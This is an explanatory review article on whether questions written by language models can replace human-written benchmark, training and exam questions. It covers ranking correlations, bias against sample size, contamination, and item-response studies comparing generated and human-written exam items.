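# Questions written by language models in place of human-written test and training questions: when the substitution holds and what it costs

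## What it means to replace human-written questions

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. Developers test a model by giving it questions and counting the right answers, and they also use questions and answers to train it. People used to write nearly all of these questions. Some were experts or teachers, and many were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks over the internet. Language models now write many of the questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from the main research conferences up to 2024. Researchers wrote new questions by hand for 43.3% of the tests and generated material with a language model for 31.2%. These shares overlap because most tests draw on more than one source.

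A generated question is one whose text a language model wrote. Human-written questions come from people, whether crowdworkers, experts or users who wanted to know something.

Most of the tests at issue are benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. GSM8K, for instance, is a set of school mathematics word problems, and a model scores a point when its final answer exactly matches the stored one. As Bean and colleagues explain, the problems are a proxy for multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the score is useful only if the proxy is good. A replacement set can therefore measure something else even if every question in it is correct.

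### Four jobs behind every test

Suppose a test uses this short notice: "The Harsay ferry sails four times a day from April to September. In other months it sails twice a day." Someone has to write a question about it, such as "How many times does the ferry sail on a day in November?" Someone also has to set the answer key, the answer that counts as correct, which here is "two". After a test-taker answers, someone has to grade the response and decide whether "twice" counts as "two".

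In a school quiz, people do all four jobs. In a traditional benchmark, a model answers the questions and a simple program grades the answers. A program that looks for an exact match would mark "twice" wrong, so for free-form answers researchers often use a judge, which is a person or model that reads the answer and decides whether it is correct.

A model can write the ferry question as well, while people still decide the answer key. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) took this approach in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, using GPT-4 Turbo to remake two reading tests, CondaQA (which tests whether a reader follows negation) and DROP (which tests counting and arithmetic over a passage). Three paid people answered each question, and the researchers kept only questions on which at least two agreed. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had at least six models write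 both the tests and the answer keys. At least ten models, including some of the writers, took the tests. A program graded most answers, and a separate judge model graded the 22% or so that were too open for a program.

| Arrangement | Writes the question | Fixes the key | Answers | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School quiz | Teacher | Teacher | Pupil | Teacher |
| Traditional benchmark | People | People | Models | Program |
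| Gill and colleagues | Model | People | Models | Program |
| Zheng and colleagues | Model | The same model | Models, including writers | Program or judge model |
| One model throughout | Model | The same model | The same model | The same model |

In the last row, mistakes can go unnoticed. Suppose the model misreads the notice and sets the key at "four". It then answers "four" and grades itself correct, so its score goes up and no one else has seen the mistake. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) study the writing and the grading separately and then together, because each can produce self-bias, the extra credit a model receives on a test it helped to write, key or grade.

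The jobs also fail independently of each other. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that human reviewers found about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions to be invalid. Of these, roughly one was ambiguous, one had a wrong answer key and 28 had grading problems, so a model that wrote questions perfectly would have fixed only one of the 30.

### Three uses for a set of questions

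Sometimes the user needs an absolute score. A tax office that plans to put a model on its helpline needs to know whether the model answers 70% or 95% of taxpayers' questions correctly. The generated set must then match the human-written set in difficulty, which is how often test-takers get a question wrong when its answer key is correct.

Sometimes a ranking is enough. If the office has already decided to buy one of five models, a test that is too hard for all of them can still show which is best. In that case, the relevant property is ranking agreement, which is how closely two tests put the same test-takers in the same order. Researchers usually express it as a rank correlation.

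Replacement questions can preserve a test's ranking of models without preserving their scores. *YourBench* (2025) rebuilt seven subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, from a few Wikipedia pages per subject. Eight models ranked in exactly the same order as on the original, but their scores were consistently lower. Eight is a small number, and any test sorts models of very different ability more easily than close rivals. Still, someone using the rebuilt test to choose among these models would have chosen correctly, but would have underrated all eight by reading the scores as MMLU scores.

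Generated questions can also rank models differently from the human-written questions they replace. In the comparison by Gill and colleagues, GPT-4o scored lowest of five models on the human-written CondaQA questions, at 69.8%, but highest on the generated version, at 84.1%. Chance probably explains some of the change in ranking, because the generated version had only 59 questions for this measure. Still, a buyer who relied on the generated version would have picked the model that came last on the original.

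Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and they can use generated questions as those examples. Gill and colleagues accept that imperfect generated data may improve training but call it unacceptable for benchmarks. One wrong answer in the key to a hundred-question test takes a point off a perfect test-taker, whereas the same error in training usually has little effect among thousands of better examples. Training also needs more questions, since a hundred excellent ones make a decent test but are far too few to train on for most purposes.

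### Why people substitute

The obvious reason to replace human-written questions is price. According to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), experts earned about $100 an hour to write and check GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and crowdworkers earned about $15 an hour on a test of social bias. *EternalMath* (2026) reports that Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, drew on nearly 1,000 specialists and a prize pool of $500,000. *EternalMath*'s own method automatically turns theorems into problems and checks them by running code. *YourBench* rebuilt seven MMLU subjects for under $15 in total, in less than five minutes each.

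Those figures are for different products, since a multiple-choice question based on Wikipedia is very different from a specialist's hardest problem. They also leave out work that people still have to do. Gill and colleagues found models "orders of magnitude cheaper" than crowdworkers for constructing the benchmarks, but still spent $1,744 on 1,242 human answers to check the answer keys.

Tests also become saturated, which means that the best models all score near the ceiling and the differences between them are within the noise. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though 42.9% of those less than two years old were already saturated. The findings partly favour generated questions, because larger tests remained better at separating models and a writer model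 can easily produce many questions. But expert-written benchmarks were also less saturated than others of similar age, and the fully generated ones, which so far show little saturation, are too new to judge.

Test questions can also leak into training data, because they end up on the public web and models train on text from there. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a set of 500 programming tasks it had helped curate. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some of the tasks, which OpenAI compares to students seeing exam problems beforehand. A newly generated question cannot have been in a model's earlier training data, although the document it was based on may have been. OpenAI responded to the leaks by arguing for more privately written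 human tasks.

In many fields and languages, there is no human-written set to replace. *AutoSciBench* (2026) cites the cost of expert annotation as a reason to build tests automatically in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging, and *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) mentions fields with little expert-written material. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) counts fewer than 30 languages, out of about 7,000, with comprehensive benchmarks that are not machine translations. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that low-resource languages, those with little digital text, typically get tests of only one to three kinds of task.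 Translated English tests are a poor substitute for locally made ones. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), results from translated tests matched local people's judgments of models less well (0.47) than results from locally made tests did (0.68).

Model-written questions are most needed in languages that have no human-written set, but models write worst in those languages. When Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write texts in Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of them degenerated into heavy repetition. Without a human-written set to compare against, such flaws can go unnoticed.

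### The basic recipe

Nearly every method for generating questions is a variation on six steps.

1. Someone chooses a specification (a description of what the questions should test) or a source document from which the writer model must draw question and answer. The ferry notice is a source document.
2. Someone writes a prompt, the instructions that a model receives as text.
3. The writer model produces many more candidates than the test needs.
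4. A filter removes the bad ones. It may be a program, another model or a further call to the same model.
5. A person, a model or a program fixes the answer key, sometimes at the same moment as the question.
6. People check a sample for validity: does each question meet its specification, and does it have a correct, unambiguous answer?

Getting valid questions from a model takes work on the prompt. Gill and colleagues started with the instructions that the human crowdworkers had received for CondaQA, and at best a quarter of the resulting questions were valid. They did better with a new prompt that told the model to find what the passage negates, undo the negation, consider what follows from that, and then write the question. They also had the model write eight questions per passage, ran a series of checks on each with further model calls, and kept the first that passed. Adding examples of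 different reasoning types to the prompt raised validity on DROP from 43.8% to 75%, but a similar addition on CondaQA lowered it from 81.2% to 37.5%, so the researchers removed the examples there.

A small spot check can also miss invalid questions. The final DROP prompt produced 16 valid questions out of 16, but in a sample of about a hundred, 88.7% were valid.

Other projects change the steps to suit their material. The *YourBench* pipeline cuts documents into passages and gives each passage to several writer models, so that no single model's tendencies dominate. Each question must include a quotation from the passage that supports its answer. A program discards questions whose quotations do not closely match the text and merges near-duplicates. Human raters then examined about 2,000 questions, with three ratings each, and found roughly 85% valid. In *MotiveBench* (2025), three reviewer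 models comment on a draft question's logic, answer and difficulty, and the writer model revises it until the reviewers have no more suggestions or a set limit is reached. Zheng and colleagues give their writer models a summary of a subject's topics and terms instead of a source document, and set quotas for difficulty and format. Their filters reduced 16,669 questions to 14,893.

A teacher can generate replacement questions in a single chat window. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), instructors typically had to generate at least 15 multiple-choice questions to get five good ones. At the other extreme, *EvalBuilder* (2026) tests AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) on building an entire cheap benchmark to stand in for an expensive one.

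### Compared with what, for what, and for whom

Whether generated questions can replace human-written ones depends on which human-written set they are compared with, what they are used for, and who takes the test.

Human-written questions can also be flawed. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. If a generated test disagrees with a set like that, either one may be at fault. Other studies have no human-written questions to compare against. Students in the retrieval-practice courses did better on quizzes after practising with generated questions than after no such practice. That is a good reason to practise, but it doesn't show whether human-written questions would have worked better.

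Evidence that model-written questions work for one use does not show that they work for another. *YourBench* put eight models in the right order, which is evidence that its questions can rank models, but not that they would make good training data.

Generated questions can satisfy expert readers and still be easier for the test-taker. Gill and colleagues showed generated and human-written questions to 16 language-technology researchers, who slightly preferred the generated ones for how well they matched the guidelines. But all five models scored higher on the generated questions in both tests. Gill and colleagues did not score people on the two versions, so we don't know whether people would also find the generated questions easier.

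## Checking a generated test against a human-written one

To find out whether a generated test gives the same results as a human-written one, someone has to give both to the same test-takers. Approval from expert readers, as in Gill and colleagues' study, doesn't show that generated questions can replace human-written ones. Kruff, Bernard and Schaer (2026), in *Validating Search Query Simulations*, reviewed 24 studies of simulated search queries and found that some researchers tested whether the queries looked like real ones, while others tested whether they produced the same results. When Kruff and colleagues computed both kinds of measure on four datasets, similarity of wording and retrieval performance fell into separate groups, so success on one is weak evidence of success on the other.

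### Running the check

To check a generated test against a human-written one, the tester gives both to the same models and compares the two sets of scores for order (which model comes first), level (how high the scores are) and spread (how far apart they are). The tester then repeats the comparison with models that weren't used to build the generated test.

The generated and human-written sets should use the same instructions, answer format and grading. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 48 benchmarks. Among its reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. If the human-written set is multiple choice and the generated set has free-form answers graded by a judge, the difference in format alone may make their results disagree.

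Repeating the comparison with new models guards against overfitting. People who build a generated test usually try it on a few models, throw out questions that every model gets right, and rewrite others. After enough rounds, the test may fit only those models. *EvalBuilder* lets the builder work with seven models and keeps three back. Once the test is finished, it collects fresh answers from all ten, because the builder could have selected or invented the saved answers. One finished test ordered 70% of pairs of models correctly among the original seven, but only 14% of the pairs that included a new model.

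### Order, level and spread

Suppose five models take both tests and get these percentages.

| Model | Human-written set | Generated set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 92 | +12 |
| B | 75 | 93 | +18 |
| C | 70 | 90 | +20 |
| D | 60 | 84 | +24 |
| E | 50 | 70 | +20 |

Spearman's rho measures agreement in order. It replaces each score with a rank and correlates the two sets of ranks. When there are no ties,

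ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A and B have swapped places, so d is 1 for each of them and 0 for the rest. That gives ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Kendall's tau also measures order, but it counts pairs of models. Five models make ten pairs, and the two tests agree on the order of nine. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the tests agree, here 0.9. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so the two give the same information on different scales. A test that ordered models at random would average 0.5 on pairwise accuracy and 0 on tau.

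Pearson's r uses the scores themselves. If x is a model's score on the human-written set, y its score on the generated set, and x̄ and ȳ the averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²).

In the example, this is about 0.94. Pearson's r equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, so adding 20 points to every score on one test, or halving every gap between its scores, would not lower r.

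Level and spread therefore need their own measures. Mean bias is the average of the generated score minus the human-set score, here 18.8 points. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the generated scores divided by that of the human-set scores. Here it is 0.79, so the models' scores are closer together on the generated test. The average absolute difference is also useful, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the mean bias.

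All of the correlations look reasonably high, but a buyer who used the generated test would choose B, even though A is the best model on the human-written set. The buyer would also expect B to answer 93% of questions correctly, when it answers 75%.

Correlation measures also aren't interchangeable. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 40 benchmarks and found that Pearson's r was typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau for the same pair of benchmarks. A reported correlation of 0.8 between two tests therefore means little unless the report names the measure, yet some researchers have applied the same threshold of 0.8 to both.

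### A wide range of models inflates the correlation

If we compare only A, B and C from the example, rho falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and tau from 0.8 to 0.33, even though the questions are the same. Seven of the original ten pairs involved D or E, and these pairs raised the correlation because D and E are so much weaker that almost any sensible test would put them last. Statisticians call the reverse effect, where correlations fall when everyone in the sample is of similar ability, restriction of range.

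Perlitz and colleagues found that real benchmarks also agree less on the order of models with neighbouring ranks than on the order of models picked at random, and the top three almost never matched across benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of a test with results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). Nearly any benchmark will put models that far apart in the right order.

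The correlation between two tests can change sign when the sample of models changes. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a rank correlation of about +0.5 between MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, across 4,576 models. Among 188 better-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Much of the reversal comes from model size, since larger models tend to do better on both tests and the two samples contain different mixes of sizes. Size doesn't explain all of it, because the correlation was still −0.68 among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The correlation for the whole population would therefore badly mislead someone choosing between models in that size range.

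So the relevant correlation is the one among the models a user might choose. A correlation across a wider range can also be reported, and it is the relevant one for someone choosing between very weak and very strong models.

### A handful of models gives a noisy answer

Restricting the comparison to close rivals leaves fewer models, which makes tau depend more on which ones are included. When Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly drew small sets of models, the standard deviation of tau approached 0.25. For one pair of well-known benchmarks, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included. They recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range available.

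Even ten models is a small sample. If two tests are unrelated, the standard error of Spearman's rho is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five models and 0.33 for ten. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) used fifteen models, which lowers it to about 0.27. That many models are enough to tell strong agreement from none, but not to tell a rho of 0.8 from 0.9 with any confidence. In the five-model example, 5 of the 120 possible orderings would give a rho of 0.9 or more, so a result that high would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

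*SlopBench* (2026) compared an automatic score for repetitive AI writing with readers' votes across 18 models. The rank correlation was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to +0.41, which is compatible with moderate agreement, moderate disagreement, or no relationship. Generating thousands more questions would make each model's score more precise, but the correlation would still be based on only 18 models.

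Averaging can also hide noise. The perfect ranking in the *YourBench* comparison came from averages over seven subjects. Pearson's r was 0.96 for those averages but only 0.38 across the 56 combinations of model and subject. The generated questions gave a good overall ranking of those models but much weaker evidence of how well a model does in one subject.

### Agreement can fail at the top

Rho and tau give mistakes at the top and bottom of the ranking equal weight, though most people care far more about the top. A variant of tau, written τ_AP, gives the top more weight. For each model from second place down in the generated ranking, it uses the share of the models above it that the human-written set also ranks above it. These shares are averaged and rescaled so that perfect agreement gives 1 and a fully reversed ranking gives −1. In the example, swapping A and B reduces τ_AP to 0.5, while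 swapping D and E instead would reduce it to 0.875. Ordinary tau is 0.8 in both cases.

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, used τ_AP to compare rankings of search systems based on GPT-4's judgements with rankings based on human judgements. The systems came from five years of a public competition with 35 to 100 entries a year. GPT-4 judged which documents were relevant to each query but did not write the queries. They also computed rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and, with their settings, depends mostly on the first three or four places.

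| Scoring method and year | Kendall's tau | τ_AP | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision, 2019 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Average precision, 2020 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| NDCG, 2019 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| NDCG, 2020 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

Average precision and NDCG are two standard ways to score a search system. With average precision, agreement was clearly worse at the top of the ranking in every year. With NDCG, the drop was smaller, and in 2019 the top places matched well. In 2020, the ordinary tau for NDCG was 0.90, the highest in the study, but there was only moderate overlap at the top. Some systems moved more than 40 places between the two rankings.

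These results probably overstate the effect of GPT-4's judgements, because the human and the model judged different queries, and some of the disagreement would have appeared even if people had judged them all. But anyone who replaces a test faces the same mix of effects, since generated questions differ from human-written ones in content as well as authorship. The practical remedy is to check the top few places directly rather than rely on a single coefficient.

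### How well human-written tests agree with each other

It is unfair to expect a generated test to correlate perfectly with a human-written one, because established benchmarks, most of them human-written, don't correlate perfectly with each other. Epoch AI found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. According to its summary, the median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories (its notes on method reverse these two figures).

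*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 benchmarks within three broad domains, using Kendall's tau to measure how similarly they ranked 11 models. Tau was 0.99 between OlympiadBench and OmniMath, two collections of olympiad-style mathematics problems. It was only 0.43 between MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and IFBench, a test of following instructions, although both were in the "knowledge and understanding" domain. These figures are rough because so few models were tested. The 95% interval for MMLU-Pro's average agreement with its domain ran from 0.21 to 0.85.

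Perlitz and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to set the threshold. They correlate many benchmarks with the same reference, and accept a new benchmark if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average. This rule makes sense for a new benchmark on a related subject, but it is too lenient for a replacement, which is supposed to be the same test with new questions. A rho of 0.73 is typical of two quite different benchmarks, so it would be a poor result for a replacement.

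A better comparison is how well the human-written set agrees with itself. The tester randomly splits it in half, ranks the models on each half, and repeats this with many different splits. If the two rankings correlate at 0.9 on average, there is little reason to expect the generated set's ranking to correlate much more strongly with the ranking from a human-written half of the same size.

Tests can also agree closely even when they cover different subjects. Sha and Zhao found that the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, from biology to economics, had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with each other. A generated physics test could therefore agree very well with a human-written history test without being a suitable replacement for it. For this reason, Desai and colleagues also look at disagreement, since a test should agree more with tests of its own subject than with tests of something else. They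 found that accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, ranks models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. The same comparison takes little extra work for a generated set, as long as the models have also taken a human-written test on a different subject.

For safety tests, the correlation to expect is much lower. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same stated purpose, such as measuring refusal or bias, often had correlations with each other near or below zero. They don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several different things. But it means a generated safety test can agree with one human-written test and disagree with another, so the tester has to decide beforehand which one it is meant to replace.

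### How many human questions to keep

Generated questions are easy to produce, so a generated set can be large enough to give precise scores, but those scores can still be biased. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) describes the same trade-off in grading, between a few human verdicts, which are noisy but unbiased, and many model verdicts, which are biased.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score on questions marked right or wrong as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. This error measures how much the score would vary across new sets of similar questions. At 50% accuracy, it is 5 percentage points for 100 human-written questions and 1.1 for 2,000 generated ones.

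The generated set also has a bias, so the typical size of its total error is √(bias² + 1.1²). This equals the 5-point error of the 100 human-written questions when the bias is √(5² − 1.1²), or about 4.9 points. If the bias is larger, the 100 human-written questions give a better estimate of the score a model would get on a very large human-written set. With the 18.8-point bias of the worked example, even eight human-written questions would give a better estimate than 2,000 generated ones.

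The calculation favors the generated set because it treats the 2,000 questions as independent. Writer models often produce several questions from each source document, and a model that misunderstands a document may get all of them wrong. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, which has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. Tripling the standard error of the generated set would raise it to about 3.4 points, and the human set would then be more accurate once the bias passed 3.7 points.

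The next table repeats the calculation for human sets of other sizes, again against 2,000 independent generated questions at 50% accuracy. The last column shows how far apart two models must score on the human set for the gap to be significant at the usual 5% level. The significance test compares the two models' answers question by question, which removes some of the noise because models tend to get the same questions wrong. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their results.

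| Human questions | Standard error (points) | Bias above which the human set is better | Smallest significant gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 19.6 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 250 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.1 |

The bias is unknown at the start and has to be estimated using the human-written questions. For one model, the gap between its scores on 100 human-written and 2,000 generated questions has a standard error of about 5.1 points, so only a bias above about 10 points can be clearly distinguished from chance. A bias of 7 points could easily go unnoticed, even though it would make the generated set less accurate than the human-written one. Testing more models is of limited help because they all answer the same 100 questions. If those questions happen to be unusually easy, the gap shifts in the same direction for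 every model.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, drew small samples of questions from large benchmarks and checked how often the samples put two models in the same order as the full benchmark. They called a ranking consistent if the orders matched at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, no method of choosing them could consistently rank models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, more than half of the comparisons among models of similar size were unreliable. Ranking close models often took about 250 questions, and at that size a random sample did about as well as methods designed to pick the most informative questions.

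A hundred human-written questions are therefore enough to catch gross inflation like that in the example. Choosing between closely matched models takes 250 to 500, and even that many may not separate models two or three points apart. Picking the questions at random is good enough, but they are no longer an independent check if someone shows them to the writer model as examples or uses them to tune its prompt.

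A tester who skips the human questions can become confident in a wrong result. Otero and colleagues examined pairs of search systems that did not differ significantly when scored with human judgements. When scored with GPT-4's judgements, 54% to 94% of these pairs did differ significantly, depending on the year and scoring method. GPT-4 had judged far more queries, which makes small differences easier to detect, and some of the differences may have been real. But with equal numbers of queries, the rate was still 36% to 72%.

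### What a small human set can correct

A shift in the overall level of scores is the easiest error to correct, and it seems to be common for search queries. In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), systems of every type scored higher on generated queries than on real ones. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) likewise concludes that bias may affect absolute scores substantially and comparisons between systems less.

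For a new model that has taken only the generated test, subtracting the mean bias from its score gives an estimate of its score on the human-written test. A model that has taken both tests doesn't need this correction, because its human-written test score is already known. The correction works well if the bias is about the same for every model, but in the worked example the bias ranged from 12 to 24 points. Subtracting the mean of 18.8 from every score would leave A nearly 7 points too low and D about 5 too high.

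It would also leave B ahead of A, because neither subtracting a constant nor stretching the scores to restore their spread can change the order of the models. Only a comparison on human-written questions can show that A is better. With their scores of 80% and 75%, and the same correlation of 0.5 between their results, the 5-point gap becomes significant at about 270 questions, and 100 would probably be too few to show which model is better.

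Survey researchers have had some success with a more refined correction. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) used a limited number of human answers to correct for bias in answers simulated by language models. Uncorrected estimates were off by as much as 214%, and the correction removed most of the bias. In a survey, though, a simulated answer and a human answer can refer to the same question and the same kind of respondent, while a generated test question usually has no matching human-written question.

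A tester could create pairs of questions by having a person and a writer model each write one on the same passage. The average difference between the tested model's results on the two versions is then the correction to its score on the generated test. Simply subtracting this difference gives a more precise estimate than using the human-written questions alone only if results on the paired questions have a correlation above 0.5. Below that, the subtraction adds more noise than it removes, and the tester would do better to report only the score on the human-written questions.

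If neither the small human set nor the generated one has a question on some part of the subject, scores on the two can agree perfectly while both miss a model's weakness there. Errors in the human answer key make the correction pull the generated scores towards the wrong target. And a bias measured on this year's models may be different for next year's, so the human questions have to stay private and new models have to answer them too.

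## Exams taken by people

When students take an exam written by a language model, the model isn't one of the test-takers, so self-bias cannot explain why its questions do better or worse than human-written ones. Exam researchers also have well-established ways of identifying bad questions from students' answers.

### Difficulty, discrimination and distractors

A teacher could turn the ferry question into multiple choice by asking how many times the ferry sails on a day in November and offering two, four, seven or ninety as answers. The wrong options are called distractors. "Four" is a good one because it is the summer figure and will catch students who read only the first sentence. Hardly anyone will choose "ninety". Researchers usually call a distractor nonfunctioning if fewer than 5% of test-takers pick it.

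The simplest measure of difficulty is the share of students who answer correctly. Discrimination is how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones. A common measure is the correlation between answering the question correctly and the score on the whole test, preferably with that question left out of the total. Researchers tend to accept values above 0.2 or 0.3. A negative value means that stronger students did worse on the question than weaker ones, which often points to ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. With a wrong key, students who give the correct answer lose the mark.

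Both measures depend on who took the test. Item response theory tries to separate the properties of a question (an "item") from the ability of the students who answered it. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

Here θ is the student's ability, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The difficulty β is the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the discrimination α is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

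If a question has β = 0 and α = 0.5, a student one standard deviation below average has a 38% chance of answering correctly, and a student one standard deviation above average has a 62% chance. If α is 1.5 instead, the chances are 18% and 82%, so the question distinguishes the two students much better. The information a question gives about a student is α²P(1 − P), where P is the student's chance of answering correctly. For an average student, this is 0.06 when α is 0.5 and 0.56 when α is 1.5, so it would take nine questions of the first kind to replace one of the second.

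### The US field study

The largest of these comparisons, *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), tested 1,686 students in 91 American college classes. In 71 classes, in subjects such as computer science and chemistry, 1,208 students took ten-question exams that OpenAI's o3-mini had written for their course. The other 478 students, in 20 statistics classes, took questions from a 2012 practice exam for Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, a standardized test based on college-level courses taught in high schools. No student took both kinds of exam.

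For each course, o3-mini received the syllabus and past homework or exams and wrote one question. A second call to the same model judged the question good or bad, and the question and its label were added to the prompt as an example for the next attempt. Rejected questions were not revised. One, for a biochemistry course, was about which mistake would get a student's report returned ungraded. Once there were 20 good questions, a final check removed any that didn't suit the course or whose answer key the judge disputed. The exam used the ten questions that the judge rated hardest, because the generated questions had seemed too easy.

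All the students had taken the same pre-test of quantitative reasoning at the start of the semester. Isley and colleagues used it to link the two groups by fitting the two-parameter formula to the pre-test and the final exams together. If two groups do equally well on the pre-test but one does worse on its final exam, the method treats that group's exam as harder. This assumes that ability stayed the same all semester. If one group learned more than the other, its exam would look easier than it was. The method also uses a single number for ability, whether the final exam was about chemistry or programming languages.

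| | Generated questions | AP Statistics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty (β) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination (α) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Exam reliability at its best point | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated ability that comes from real differences between students rather than from measurement error. These figures are for the ability level that each exam measured best.

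Isley and colleagues' claim that the two kinds of question are comparable is fair for discrimination but hard to accept for difficulty. The difference in discrimination was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.25. The difference in difficulty was 0.79 (0.65 to 0.94), which is most of a standard deviation of student ability. With the average values, the formula gives an average student a 64% chance of answering a typical generated question correctly, compared with 40% for a typical AP question.

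The comparison also somewhat favored the generated questions. They were tailored to each course, while the AP questions came from an existing set of 24, from which o3-mini picked those that fitted each statistics class, hardest first. An exam written by the lecturer for that class would have been a tougher comparison. The extended version by Isley and colleagues shows that the writer model's prompt also included five AP questions as examples, so the generated questions drew partly on the human-written ones.

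A typical generated question also had far fewer answers, about 17 (the size of one class) compared with about 200 for a typical AP question. When a question has few answers, the statistical model pulls its estimate towards the general average, which can make a bad question look ordinary. This may partly explain why no generated question had low discrimination, while two of the 24 AP questions did. The study is decent evidence that the generated questions worked on average, but weak evidence that few of them were faulty.

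### When the same students answer both kinds

The results are less favourable when the same students answer both kinds of question, a design that also needs no pre-test to link two groups. *Looks good on paper* describes two studies of PREPARE, a workflow for generating multiple-choice questions with a language model. In the first, 109 university lecturers chose questions for a mock exam, and 45% of their choices were generated questions. In the second, 336 first-year students answered generated and instructor-written questions. The generated ones were weaker overall, even though lecturers had rated the two kinds about equally.

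Three medical studies published in 2026 used the same design.

| Test-takers | Questions (generated / human) | Correct answers (generated / human) | Correlation with test score (generated / human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 doctors, Singapore | 30 / 30 | 64% / 70% | 0.09 / 0.18 |
| 159 students, Australia | 25 / 25 | 66% / 59% | 0.17 / 0.23 |
| 157 students, Germany | 15 / 14 | 79% / 81% | 0.17 / 0.16 |

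The Singapore study, *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (2026), is the most informative about editing. ChatGPT-5.1 drafted the questions, and clinician-educators corrected the medical content and wording and reviewed the distractors. The doctors, who didn't know which questions were which, rated both kinds about equally for clarity, relevance and difficulty. But stronger candidates did worse than weaker ones on six of the 30 generated questions and on three of the 30 human-written ones. Five of those six generated questions had at least three nonfunctioning distractors. The difference in average discrimination was borderline (P = 0.04, against the study's threshold of 0.025).

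Reliability was 0.38 for the generated set and 0.60 for the human-written one. The researchers estimated that an exam would need 116 generated questions to reach a reliability of 0.70, but only 48 human-written ones. The generated questions seem to have tested the same knowledge, but with more noise. Two tests with these reliabilities should correlate at about √(0.38 × 0.60), or 0.48, if they measure exactly the same thing, and the doctors' two scores correlated at 0.49. With 73 doctors, this is only a rough check.

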